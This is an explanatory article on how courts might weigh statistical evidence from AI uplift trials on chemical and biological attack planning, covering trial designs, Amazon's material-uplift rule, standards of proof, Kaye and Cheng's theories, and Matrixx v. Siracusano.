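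Whether this result was significant depended on the choice of test. The researchers had originally registered a test based on the bell curve, but switched to Fisher's exact test because too few people had completed the core tasks for the original test to be reliable. They switched before unblinding, so they could not have chosen the test to get a particular result. For cell culture, where successes were plentiful, the original test gives a p-value of about 0.042, which would have been significant.

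The lower p-value of 0.025 comes from leaving out 25 people who dropped out or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. A developer might object that this weakens the protection of random assignment, because the people who stay with a chatbot's help may differ from those who stay without it. A regulator might reply that a determined attacker would not skip sessions. The objection has limited force in this trial because the two groups lost almost the same number of people (13 and 12). However, the risk ratio rose only from 1.25 to 1.28, so the drop in the p-value to below 0.05 is weak evidence that the models help persistent people more.

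Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several individual tasks, reasoning that each involved a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks they had named as secondary outcomes would have lowered the cut-off to 0.0125, and even a p-value of 0.025 would have failed. OpenAI and Active Site made opposite choices about whether to correct for multiple tests, and in each case the choice determined whether a result was significant. The better evidence for a benefit in cell culture is that several measures agree. People with the models also succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

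After seeing how few people had finished the harder tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They assumed that AI's effect is similar but not identical across tasks, so the model pulls each task's estimate towards the average. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. They used the model to predict the effect on a new, similar task and got a risk ratio of 1.42, with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. The upper end of the risk ratio's interval, 2.62, happens to match the primary endpoint's.

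The estimates of 0.79 and 1.42 measure different things. The lower one is for completing three tasks, including two very hard ones, and the higher one is for a single typical task. A model could help people with many separate steps and still leave almost everyone unable to complete the whole sequence. The participants' progress fits this explanation, because when Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

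A post-hoc analysis like this one can be correct, and it uses far more of the data than the primary endpoint does. The researchers chose among four versions of the model by how well each predicted held-out results, and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But they decided to pool the tasks only after the primary analysis had proved uninformative, and readers cannot know what they would have tried if pooling had been uninformative too. Nobody can accuse the researchers of choosing the primary endpoint to suit the data, but it provides very little information.

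The timing of a change to a trial's plan matters more than the change itself. Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task after the sessions had ended, because the supplies they provided had made the original mark unrealistic. This would look suspicious if they had known which group it would favor, but they made the change before unblinding, and a court could check this against their registered statistical plan.

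### A fourfold gain at the computer

Zhang and colleagues published their results in the same month and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI models did better on seven of the eight. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the average score was 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without.

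The paper's summary states that novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, so a success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high. An odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same data. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that made novices four times as accurate, whether it had broken its promise could depend on which ratio was used.

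The trial is also smaller than its number of answers suggests. Ten people without a science background worked on six of the eight problem sets, and the study's allocation plan assigned them nearly 400 answers. They alternated between working with and without the models, which cancels out differences in ability but is not random assignment. The longer coding and design problems went to 47 people with technical backgrounds, who usually did one each. Forty answers from one person are weaker evidence than one answer each from 40 people, so the reliability of the interval of 2.63 to 6.87 depends on how the analysis handles repeated answers. Even so, the gain is so large, and appears on so many kinds of problem, that chance is an unlikely explanation.

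The comparison with experts is weaker because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had an hour and a half or more. With that extra time, novices with the models beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores, a result that seems close to the "expert-level assistance" in the state laws.

The computer study and the laboratory trial can both be right. They tested models of the same generation, so a better model does not explain the difference. Their intervals also conflict less than their main results do. In the laboratory trial, 6.6% of people succeeded without a model. At that baseline, the computer study's odds ratio of 4.16 would raise the success rate to about 23%, a risk ratio of about 3.4, which is outside the laboratory trial's interval. But the low end of the computer study's interval, an odds ratio of 2.63,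 would correspond to a risk ratio of about 2.4, which the laboratory trial's interval includes.

The more important explanation is that the two trials measured different abilities. Someone answering a question in 90 minutes benefits greatly from a tool that finds and explains the relevant facts. Over eight weeks, someone with only a search engine can find many of the same facts, and both groups still have to handle the cells and equipment. Participants in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models also made mistakes that novices could not spot. For one core task, the models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and supplies, and participants with access to them requested the correct materials no more often than participants without them.

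One result from the computer study supports this explanation. The models failed to help in only one problem set, a long virology design exercise for which the researchers had given both groups the scientific paper containing the crucial information. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. However, only about 15 people did this exercise, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

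A state trying to show that a model gives people dangerous knowledge would therefore cite Zhang and colleagues, while a developer trying to show that knowledge is not enough would cite Hong and colleagues. Neither trial measured the probability of a successful attack. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closer because participants had to do the laboratory work, but the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

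### Amazon's test for "material uplift"

Researchers in the earlier trials had not agreed beforehand on how much uplift would matter, a problem Gupta and colleagues set out to fix. They recruited 527 people with little relevant education and asked them to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts who did not know which plans involved the AI model rated each stage for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, among other measures.

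In each domain, the researchers formed three groups of roughly 45 people. The first group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The second wrote a plan without the model and then stopped, and the third wrote a plan with the model from the start. "Generative uplift" is the difference between plans that people wrote from scratch with and without the model. "Revisionist uplift" is the improvement when people used the model to revise a plan they already had.

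Amazon counted uplift as material only if at least one measure met two conditions in both comparisons. The difference had to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, and the gain had to be at least 10% of the measure's range (one point on a scale from 0 to 10). Amazon found material uplift only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, people who revised their plans improved on operational measures, such as avoiding the police, by an amount close to the threshold, but Amazon recorded no material uplift because both comparisons had to meet the conditions.

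An invented example shows what each condition does. Suppose experts rate plans on 20 independent measures, each from 0 to 10, and the standard error of every comparison is 0.3 points. The second column of the table gives the chance that at least one measure passes when the model has no effect. The remaining columns give the chance that a measure fails when the model improves it.

| Rule | False alarm, if the model does nothing | Miss, if the true gain is 1 point | Miss, if the true gain is 1.5 points |
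|---|---|---|---|
| Significant at 5% in one comparison | 40% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Same, with a Bonferroni correction | 2.5% | 38% | 2% |
| Same, and an observed gain of at least 1 point | 0.9% | 50% | 5% |
| Same, and all of this in a second, independent comparison | Under 0.001% | 75% | 9% |

The Bonferroni correction cuts false alarms from 40% to 2.5%. The two remaining conditions reduce that risk to almost nothing, but they raise the chance of missing a one-point gain from 38% to 75%. More participants would not solve this. If the true gain is exactly one point, the observed gain will fall below one point by chance about half the time in a trial of any size, so a rule that requires two successes will miss the gain about three times in four. The rule works much better for effects well above the one-point threshold.

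Amazon's rule is less strict than the table suggests in one respect, because a single measure is enough to meet it. A model that improves plans in many ways therefore has many chances to meet the rule. These extra chances matter less if the measures are closely related, and experts who rate a plan as accurate will often rate it as complete too.

Both comparisons have weaknesses that no significance test can fix. The revision comparison has no control group, since nobody spent a second day improving a plan without the model, so some of the "revisionist uplift" may come from the extra time. Requiring generative uplift as well protects against crediting the model with that gain, which is a better reason for the double condition than reducing chance errors.

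The 10% threshold has a different problem, which is that it doesn't account for how likely success was to begin with. Two expert panels estimated the chance that biological plans written with the model would cause mass casualties, and the lower of the two panel averages was 2.6%. If the model had doubled that chance from 1.3% to 2.6%, the gain would have been 1.3 percentage points. Amazon's rule would have required ten, so it would have missed a doubling in the chance of mass casualties, which a safety rule should catch.

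The threshold would also have given different results from the significance tests in the earlier trials. In OpenAI's trial, the experts' gain of 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10 is just short of the threshold of 10% of the range. In the Active Site trial, the cell-culture gain of 13.6 percentage points is well above the threshold, even though it was not significant among all participants.

Amazon also asked experts to judge the quality of the model's instructions in isolation. The share of sampled material they rated as at least equal to the teaching of an expert with a PhD ranged from 19% for biological plans to 69% for chemical plans. All four domains exceeded Amazon's 10% threshold. A state that had to prove "expert-level assistance" might find these ratings more useful than the uplift result, and could cite them even for the three domains where Amazon found no material uplift.

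After the trial, Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters to reduce the radiological risk. It then repeated the test and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The rule almost never gives a false alarm, so the first result was good evidence of danger. The second result is weaker evidence of safety, because the model would also pass if the test missed a remaining effect.

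### Trials with 2026 models

Few of the published trials tested models released in 2026. The clearest example is Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, in which PhD biologists wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, and the difference was significant. An earlier Anthropic trial found that experts did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5. Neither trial included laboratory work. The newest model in Amazon's trial may also date from 2026, but Amazon did not name it.

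No public trial appears to have tested novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Participants in the Active Site trial finished in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had released newer models, so a developer citing the trial today would be relying on results from systems at least a year old.

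## Matching standards of proof to confidence intervals

The preponderance standard requires a probability above 50%, and trial reports give confidence intervals at stated percentages. A judge might be tempted to match the two by using a 50% interval for preponderance and a wider one, perhaps 75%, for clear and convincing evidence. The party alleging uplift would win if the whole interval lay above a risk ratio of 1.

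In the invented trial, with 16 successes against 10, the 50% interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.24 to 2.06 and the 75% interval from 1.04 to 2.47. Both exclude 1, so the party alleging uplift would win under either standard, even though the p-value was 0.21.

The shortcut doesn't produce a single rule, because a judge could choose either a two-sided interval or a one-sided bound. A two-sided 50% interval leaves out a quarter of the probability at each end. A one-sided 50% bound is the estimate itself, so any surplus of successes in the model group would be enough, even 11 against 10.

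A confidence level is also not the probability that a claim is true, as the earlier example of 100 models showed. Evidence can therefore pass a test at the 95% level and still fail the preponderance standard.

People keep using the shortcut because it sometimes gives the right answer. If an analyst initially treats every size of effect as equally likely, the probability of uplift is close to one minus the one-sided p-value. In the invented trial that p-value was 0.10, and the analyst with the neutral prior was 89% sure that the model helped. But the agreement depends on the prior, and a confidence interval doesn't show whether the prior is reasonable.

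### Cohen's proposal and Kaye's reply

In 1985 the law professor Neil Cohen proposed a more careful way to use confidence intervals in court. He was troubled by imaginary cases in which the probability seems high enough but most lawyers expect the plaintiff to lose. In one, a rodeo organizer sues a spectator for not paying, and the only evidence is that 501 spectators did not pay and 499 did. Kaye (1987), in *Apples and Oranges*, restates Cohen's theory and rejects it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

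1. The probability that a judge gives to a claim is an estimate from limited evidence, like a percentage calculated from a sample.
2. Two equal estimates can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Six heads in ten tosses and 600,000 heads in a million both suggest a 60% chance of heads, but the larger sample is far more reliable.
3. A confidence interval measures this difference.
4. A party therefore meets its burden only if the whole interval, and not just the best estimate, lies above the required probability.
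5. Under the preponderance standard, the confidence level should make a mistaken finding for the plaintiff as likely as a mistaken finding for the defendant, because civil law treats the two sides equally.

In Cohen's main example, a seller called High-Tech sues a customer for the price of a computer chip lost in the post. High-Tech has to prove that the chip worked. It tested 100 chips from the same batch, and 51 worked. The best estimate of the probability that the lost chip worked is therefore just above one half, but a one-sided 95% confidence interval extends down to 42.8%, so Cohen concludes that High-Tech has not met its burden.

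Kaye finds it plausible that firmer evidence should count for more, but he denies that a confidence interval can measure how firmly a judge should believe something. The interval in the chip case concerns the share of working chips in the batch, while the burden of persuasion concerns belief in a claim. Similarly, a coin's true chance of heads determines how biased it is, but not how sure anyone should be that it is biased. Kaye calls Cohen's theory "incoherent" because it treats a long-run frequency as a degree of belief.

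Kaye also objects to the idea that equal error rates treat the parties equally. He argues that the burden of persuasion depends on how much harm a mistake does, which is separate from how often mistakes happen. In his view, Cohen's method therefore lacks the information needed to set that burden.

### Three tests on one batch of chips

To show that the rules differ, Kaye simplifies the chip case. The batch came from one of two machines. In the poor machine's batches, 50% of the chips work, and in the better machine's batches, 60% work. The poor machine makes twice as many batches as the better one. A court sees a sample of 100 chips and has to decide which machine made the batch.

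The .05 test, the ordinary significance test, limits mistaken findings for the better machine to about 5% of the cases in which the poor machine made the batch. Cohen's equalized test sets the cut-off where the two error rates are about the same. The more-probable-than-not test combines the sample with the two-to-one odds in favor of the poor machine, and the court finds for the better machine only if the resulting probability that it made the batch exceeds 50%.

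The table uses Kaye's error rates. Its last column converts them into numbers of mistakes in 900 cases, of which 600 involve batches from the poor machine and 300 involve batches from the better one.

| Test | Working chips needed | False finding for the better machine | Missed finding for the better machine | Mistakes in 900 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | At least 58 | 5% | 34% | 132 |
| Equalized | More than 55 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 142 |
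| More probable than not | At least 57 | 8% | 27% | 129 |

With 56 working chips, the better machine's probability is about 43%, but a court using the equalized test would find for it. With 57, the probability is about 53%, but a court using the .05 test would find against it. Only the third test follows the preponderance standard in both cases.

The gap between 129 and 132 mistakes is small because the two cut-offs happen to be close. If the better machine made twice as many batches as the poor one, the more-probable-than-not test would need only 54 working chips and would produce about 130 mistakes in 900 cases. The .05 test would still require 58, because it ignores how common each kind of batch is, as does the equalized test, and it would produce about 219 mistakes.

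Kaye's argument assumes that false findings and missed findings are equally serious in civil cases, so that a court should want as few mistakes as possible, whichever side they favor. He acknowledges that some commentators reject this assumption. His test also requires knowing how often each machine is used, and nobody knows what share of AI models give uplift.

The example also shows why a court must be clear about what a party has to prove. If 51 chips in the sample worked, there is an 81% probability that the poor machine made the batch. But High-Tech only had to prove that one chip worked, and even the poor machine makes working chips half the time. Kaye puts the probability that the chip worked at 52%, so High-Tech wins under the preponderance standard if nothing else counts against it. Courts must likewise distinguish a claim that a model gives some uplift from a claim that it doubles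 success.

### Where the thresholds come from

We can derive the threshold for a finding from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng, 2013) sets out the standard method. Let C1 be the loss from a false finding, C2 the loss from a missed finding, and p the probability that the claim is true.

If the court finds for the claim, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it rejects the claim, the expected cost is p × C2. Finding for the claim is cheaper when (1 − p) × C1 is less than p × C2, which rearranges to:

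p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Suppose a false finding of uplift and a missed one would each cost $30 million, and the probability of uplift is 40%. Finding uplift has an expected cost of $18 million and rejecting the claim has one of $12 million, so the court should reject it. At 60% the two costs are reversed, and the court should find uplift. When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold for finding uplift is 50%, whatever the amount. If a false finding costs three times as much as a missed one, the threshold is 75%, and if it costs ten times as much, about 91%. The threshold falls below 50% when a missed danger would cost more than a needless safeguard, which is the basic case for a precautionary standard.

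Neither the number of participants nor the width of an interval appears in the formula. They matter only through their effect on p.

### What judges mean by "clear and convincing"

No statute says how heavily to weigh each kind of error under the clear and convincing evidence standard, but some judges have said what probability they would require. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), a sentencing case in the federal trial court for the Eastern District of New York (E.D.N.Y.), Judge Jack Weinstein had to decide whether a defendant belonged to an organized crime family. He asked ten judges of his court about standards of proof, and eight put clear and convincing evidence at 60% to 75%. One called the standard "elusive and unhelpful", and another could not give a number. All ten put preponderance at 51% or just above 50%.

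Under the error-cost formula, a threshold between 60% and 75% means that a false finding counts as one and a half to three times as bad as a missed one. Weinstein reasoned similarly when he applied a stricter variant, "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence, which he put at about 80%. He explained that this meant he would rather accept four errors against the government than more than one against the defendant. He found the probability of membership to be at least 80%. In *U.S. v. Fatico*, the appeals court quoted that finding and affirmed his decision.

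Other surveys give less consistent results. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) cites a survey that Rita Simon and Linda Mahan published in 1971, in which judges put preponderance at 6.1 out of 10 on average, while jurors and students put it at 7.3. Those jurors wanted as much certainty for an ordinary civil claim as most of the E.D.N.Y. judges wanted for clear and convincing evidence. In the article's own survey, trial judges gave almost identical figures for preponderance and for probable cause, the standard for an arrest, although the law treats probable cause as weaker.

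Numbers may still influence verdicts if jurors hear them. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an experiment in which students acted as jurors in criminal trials. Rewording the standard of proof made no difference to their verdicts, but when it was stated as 51%, 71% or 91%, the higher figures led to more acquittals.

An uplift claim with a probability above 75% would have satisfied all eight E.D.N.Y. judges who gave a figure, and one below 60% would have satisfied none. Between those figures, the outcome would have depended on the judge. These are opinions from one court and do not bind other judges.

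### The Active Site trial as evidence

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much these probabilities depend on choices a court would have to make. It reported a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. To convert this interval into probabilities, we can assume that the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution whose middle 95% matches the interval. The distribution is then centred on a ratio of 1.39, with a standard deviation of 0.32 on the logarithmic scale.

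A ratio of 1 is 1.03 standard deviations below the centre, which gives an 85% probability of some uplift. Hong and colleagues calculated 85.5% from their full model, so the approximation works well at this threshold. It gives a 41% probability of a ratio above 1.5 and a 13% probability of one above 2. Centring the curve on 1.42 instead would change the three approximate probabilities to 86%, 43% and 14%.

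Two rows of the table below use the counts for a single outcome, without the pooled model. For these rows, the calculation treats the published confidence interval in the same way and adds a flat prior, which assumes that every value of the logarithm was equally likely before the trial. The core sequence is the primary endpoint, which is completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome and method | Any uplift | Ratio above 1.5 | Ratio above 2 |
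|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, counts alone | 35% | 15% | 6% |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 78% | 30% | 7% |
| Typical task, pooled model | 85% | 41% | 13% |
| Cell culture, counts alone | 96% | 9% | 0% |

The choice of flat prior hardly matters here. The neutral prior from the invented trial, which is flat in a different way, gives 36% and 7% for the primary endpoint instead of 35% and 6%.

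The choice of endpoint matters much more. A party that had to prove some uplift by a preponderance of the evidence would lose on the primary endpoint, at 35%, but win on cell culture, at 96%, which would meet even the clear and convincing standard.

The choice of statistical method can also reverse the conclusion about a single endpoint. Using their pooled model, the researchers estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8% probability of some uplift. The counts alone gave a probability of 35% for the same 153 people and the same outcome. The pooled estimate is higher because the model also uses results from the other tasks. A court would have to decide whether help with a task such as cell culture is good evidence of help with the whole sequence. If it thinks the tasks require very different kinds of help, the 35% figure is the better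 guide.

The size of the alleged uplift matters just as much. On the typical-task estimate, a party would win if it alleged only some uplift but lose if it alleged an increase of at least 50%. Cell culture is the best outcome for proving some uplift, but it can't prove a doubling because 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded. Even if everyone using the model succeeded, the risk ratio would be only 1.81.

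Finally, the probability of uplift depends on the prior. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence, a risk ratio of 2.25. Suppose a judge adopts that forecast as her prior and allows for an error of up to a factor of three either way, giving a 95% range of 0.75 to 6.75. When she combines this prior with the counts for the primary endpoint, the probability of some uplift is 79% instead of 35%. The developer would object that the forecasters were badly wrong about how many people would succeed in either group, so their view of the ratio deserves little trust.

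A sceptical prior has the opposite effect. The cell-culture counts are at most about 4.5 times as likely if the model changes the success rate as if it makes no difference. A judge who started out 10% sure that the model helps and 90% sure that it makes no difference could therefore end up at most about 33% sure that it helps. She would find against uplift, although the same counts gave 96% with a flat prior.

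### Who chooses the prior

These reversals raise an objection to putting a number on proof, since whoever chooses the prior can sometimes decide who wins. Leaving the prior out does not solve the problem, because a judge who reads a probability straight from the trial is using a flat prior without saying so. Cheng argues that courts applying the preponderance standard already neglect base rates. In an uplift case, that would mean ignoring how often models of this kind help people.

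An expert witness could avoid choosing a prior by reporting how much initial doubt it would take to change the result. For cell culture, a judge who initially put the chance that the model helps below about 18% could not reach 50% on the counts alone. The judge could then consider whether the other evidence justifies starting above that figure. This is a simple form of sensitivity analysis, which Kaye lists among the more promising ways to express confidence in a probability.

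Some critics reject any attempt to quantify standards of proof. Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics*, argues that lawyers have greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials. Even if such methods made verdicts more accurate, he thinks they would conflict too much with other values to justify general use. Schachtman Law's *Reinventing the Burden of Proof*, written from a practising lawyer's point of view, makes the more practical objection that in most cases there is no principled way to calculate a probability.

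That complaint applies less to uplift trials, because they produce counts, which are not available for most disputed facts. But in a lawsuit the counts bear only on the question of uplift. A trial of volunteers cannot give the probability that an executive knew about a risk or that investors were misled. The fact finder could reasonably use a calculated probability in the finding on uplift and judge everything else in the ordinary way.

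### Thin evidence

Cohen's original worry remains even if confidence intervals were the wrong remedy. If 11 of 100 people succeed with a model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the probability of some uplift is about 59% under a flat prior. One extra success would then meet the preponderance standard, and few judges would be comfortable with that result.

Philosophers discuss this problem using John Maynard Keynes's concept of "weight". *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* (Peden, 2018) explains weight as the amount of relevant evidence, as distinct from how strongly that evidence favors a conclusion. If half the beans in a sample from a bag are red, the estimate that half the beans in the bag are red has far more weight when the sample contains 1,000 beans than when it contains two. Evidence can also add weight while lowering a probability. For example,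 a forecast of calm weather makes wind tomorrow less likely but adds to the weight of the evidence about it.

Peden thinks new evidence can also reduce weight, by making the overall picture vaguer. That could happen if a court learned that an unknown share of an internet-only group had been using chatbots. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported occasional use of AI tools, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

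Peden defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's measure of weight. The measure gives each claim a range of probabilities, and the weight is one minus the width of that range, so a claim with a probability between 50% and 75% has a weight of 0.75. Kyburg derives the ranges from known frequencies in similar cases, but a court would have hardly any frequencies to use because there are so few published uplift trials.

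Kaye argues that thin evidence should not change how a court uses its best estimate. He gives the example of a researcher who claimed that at least 77% of the criminal suspects who fail a polygraph test are lying. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is roughly between 67% and 87%. But the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, so 77% is still the best figure to compare with a threshold. In *Do We Need a Calculus of Weight to Understand Proof*, Kaye also argues that even proof beyond reasonable doubt needs no separate measure of weight, because a probability can already account for gaps in the evidence.

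Some of the difficulty goes away when a party states how much uplift it alleges. A trial with 1,010 successes against 1,000, in groups of 10,000, also gives about a 59% probability of some uplift. But it gives practically no chance that the model doubles the success rate, while the trial with 11 successes against 10 still gives about a 7% chance. The two trials look equally strong only when the party alleges uplift of any size.

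Kaye treats thin evidence mainly as a reason to gather more. If a party could easily have produced better evidence and did not, a court may draw an inference against it. The rodeo organizer loses on this reasoning because it could have found a witness or a ticket stub. An uplift trial is much more expensive, so it would be unfair to expect an injured person to run one, but a large developer has less excuse for relying on a tiny trial.

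Callen would go further and have jurors ask whether there is enough evidence for any finding. He points out that successful decision-makers check whether they have enough information and fall back on a default rule when they don't. In law, the burden of persuasion supplies that rule. American courts can also enter judgment against a party whose evidence is insufficient without considering the other side's evidence. On Callen's view, a party with only 11 successes against 10 could lose despite the 59%. Kaye's approach would allow that only if the missing evidence changed the probability or counted against that party.

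### Comparing rival accounts

Cheng doubts that preponderance means a probability above 50%. He argues that jurors compare the parties' stories, so the plaintiff should win if her story is more probable than the defendant's, given the evidence. The 50% threshold is correct only when the defendant's story is simply that the plaintiff's is false, which is the case in a dispute over whether a model gives any uplift but often not in disputes over how much it gives.

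Cheng's test could change the outcome of a case based on the typical-task estimate. Suppose a state alleges that a model raises success by at least half, which has a probability of 41%, and the developer answers that it gives no help, which has a probability of 15%. The remaining 44% covers modest help, with a risk ratio between 1 and 1.5. The state would lose under a 50% threshold but win under Cheng's test, because 41% is more than 15%. The developer would have won under Cheng's test if it had admitted modest help and denied only the larger effect, because 44% is more than 41%.

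Cheng's main argument for his test is that it avoids the conjunction paradox. Suppose a victim must prove that a developer was careless, that its model helped the attacker, and that the help led to the injury. If the three are independent and each has a probability of 60%, the probability that all three are true is only about 22%. She would lose under a strict 50% rule even though she proved every element. Under Cheng's test, she would win against a defendant who denied all three, because the probability that all three are false is only about 6%.

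Schachtman Law objects that a defendant has no duty to offer a story. A developer might present no evidence and just show, by cross-examining the state's expert, that the trial was unreliable. The developer might then deserve to win, even though there is no second story whose probability could be divided into that of the state's story. Cheng answers this kind of objection by saying that jurors would construct the best story they could for the side that offered none. That is plausible for a car crash, but without expert help jurors would struggle to do it for a dispute about laboratory skills.

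*Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* also favors comparing stories but rejects Cheng's use of numbers to do so. It defends relative plausibility, the theory that fact finders should ask which story makes the most sense, considering its coherence, its account of causes and how much of the evidence it covers. The article argues that the theory matches court practice and the way people naturally reason, and that it avoids the paradoxes of mathematical probability.

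Under the relative plausibility standard, the best explanation of the Active Site trial is the one already given, that the models helped novices with separate steps but rarely got them through the whole sequence. Neither the claim that the models were useless nor the claim that they doubled people's chances of finishing explains most of the evidence.

Statistics would still be necessary under the relative plausibility theory. A juror who doesn't know how easily chance produces four successes in one group and five in the other might build a story around the difference, for example that the models distracted people. The theory also gives no figure for how much better one story must be, so it is hard to apply when a statute or a company's own framework sets a numerical threshold for uplift.

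## Matrixx v. Siracusano and statements about risk

A company's statement about a risk can be misleading even if nobody has proved that the risk is real. The leading American decision on this point is the Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Investors sued the maker of a cold remedy for playing down reports of a side effect, and the company replied that the reports were not statistically significant evidence. An AI developer that announces "no significant uplift" after a small trial might one day have to make a similar defense.

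### Zicam and loss of smell

About 70% of Matrixx's sales came from Zicam, a nasal spray and gel containing zinc. The company asked the courts to dismiss the investors' lawsuit before anyone had presented evidence, so the judges had to assume that the allegations were true.

According to those allegations, a specialist in smell disorders called Matrixx's customer service line in 1999 about a cluster of patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam. In 2002 a University of Colorado researcher told a Matrixx vice president about older studies linking zinc to loss of smell, and the vice president told her that other customers had complained too. By September 2003 one of her colleagues had seen ten such patients. When the two researchers prepared to present the cases at a medical conference, Matrixx warned the colleague that he did not have permission to name the company or its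 products.

Matrixx told investors in October 2003 that revenue would rise by more than 50%, and in January 2004 it raised the forecast to 80%. A November 2003 filing warned that product liability claims might hurt the business, but didn't mention that two customers had already sued.

At the end of January, a news agency reported that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking into the complaints, and the share price fell from $13.55 to $11.97. Matrixx responded that the claims were "completely unfounded and misleading" and that clinical trials had found "no statistically significant difference" in side effects between the remedy and a placebo. The price recovered to $13.40, then dropped to $9.94 on the day a television program covered the cases. Later in February, the company disclosed that its own panel of experts had found too little evidence to determine whether the product affected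 smell.

### The rule Matrixx wanted

The investors sued under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, which prohibit misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Matrixx argued that reports of side effects could not be material unless they were numerous enough to establish a statistically significant risk. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case. Three federal appeals courts had already required statistical significance in similar cases, according to Brecher's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2012).

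All nine justices rejected the rule. They applied an existing test, under which an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". "Significantly" has its everyday meaning here. The Court reasoned that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor sometimes would too. When the FDA warned Matrixx about Zicam in 2009, it cited 130 reports and some published research on zinc, but no statistically significant data.

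The Court also limited its decision by saying that the mere existence of side-effect reports is not enough to make them material. The FDA received nearly 500,000 such reports in 2009 alone, and a report that someone fell ill after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug was responsible. The Court required "something more", which can come from statistical significance or from the source, content and context of the reports. In the Zicam case, the reports came from medical specialists, one patient had felt severe burning just before losing his sense of smell, and earlier studies suggested a biological explanation.

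A company can keep even material information private if nothing it has said makes its silence misleading. The Court noted that companies can control what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". Matrixx could have kept quiet about the side effect if it had not promised rapid growth and declared its product safe.

Investors must also show that a company intended to deceive them or, as the Court assumed without deciding, that it was deliberately reckless. Matrixx argued that statistical significance should decide this issue too, because a company could innocently ignore a few meaningless reports. The Court instead looked at what the company had done. Matrixx had hired a consultant, planned animal studies and stopped a researcher from naming Zicam, all of which suggested that it took the reports seriously. Its press release also implied that studies had shown Zicam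 did not cause loss of smell, although the company had not studied the question.

Brecher criticizes "something more" as too vague to tell a company when it must disclose, and fears that companies will protect themselves by burying investors in trivial warnings. But Matrixx's rule would have been less clear than it looked. In Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011), Kaye points out that neither the company nor the Court explained how to calculate a p-value for a series of doctors' reports, which requires estimating how many users would have lost their sense of smell anyway. If there were 12 reports and eight were expected by chance, the p-value would be about 0.11, but if five were expected, it would be about 0.005. The expected number depends on whether users are compared with everyone, with people who have colds, or with users of other nasal sprays. Kaye expects that a significance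 rule would mainly have rewarded lawyers who hired inventive statisticians.

### What the Court said about causation

The Court held only that the investors had alleged enough, on materiality and on state of mind, for their case to continue. It did not decide that Zicam causes loss of smell, or that Matrixx had committed fraud. In more general remarks, it called the premise that statistical significance is the only reliable sign of causation "flawed". It observed that data on rare events may be too scarce for a significant result, that ethics may rule out a randomized trial, and that courts often let experts testify about causation on other evidence. But it declined to define what counts as reliable evidence of causation.

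Kaye agrees with the result but thinks courts should read these remarks narrowly. His argument has three parts:

- The question in the case was what investors would want to know. They have reason to care about reports that might lead to lawsuits or government action, whether or not the product is harmful.
- Doctors' reports are anecdotes. Without a comparison group, they cannot even show that users lose their sense of smell more often than other people.
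- A statistically significant association would still not prove causation, because something else about the users might explain it. Ruling that out takes a well-designed study.

Within days of the decision, Kaye complained in For-Sci-Law's *The Mattrix* (2011) that the Court had confused statistical significance with study design. He particularly objected to the justices treating the timing of one patient's symptoms as a sign of "a reliable causal link".

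The opinion can reasonably be read more broadly. The remarks on causation are part of the Court's argument, because it inferred what investors would do from how doctors and regulators judge causes. If it was wrong about the experts, its conclusion about investors has less support. The Court also cited three injury cases that had nothing to do with investors. Its point about ethics applies even more strongly to AI misuse than to cold remedies, because nobody can run a randomized trial of real attacks.

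Kaye's reading is still the better guide to proof. An investor can sensibly sell shares because the FDA is suspicious, even if the suspicion later turns out to be wrong, so the decision in *Matrixx* doesn't depend on the experts having proved anything. The broader reading is right that a result can be evidence without being statistically significant. A state could cite *Matrixx* against a developer who claimed that 16 successes against 10 were no evidence at all, but the decision would not help the state show that the model caused the difference.
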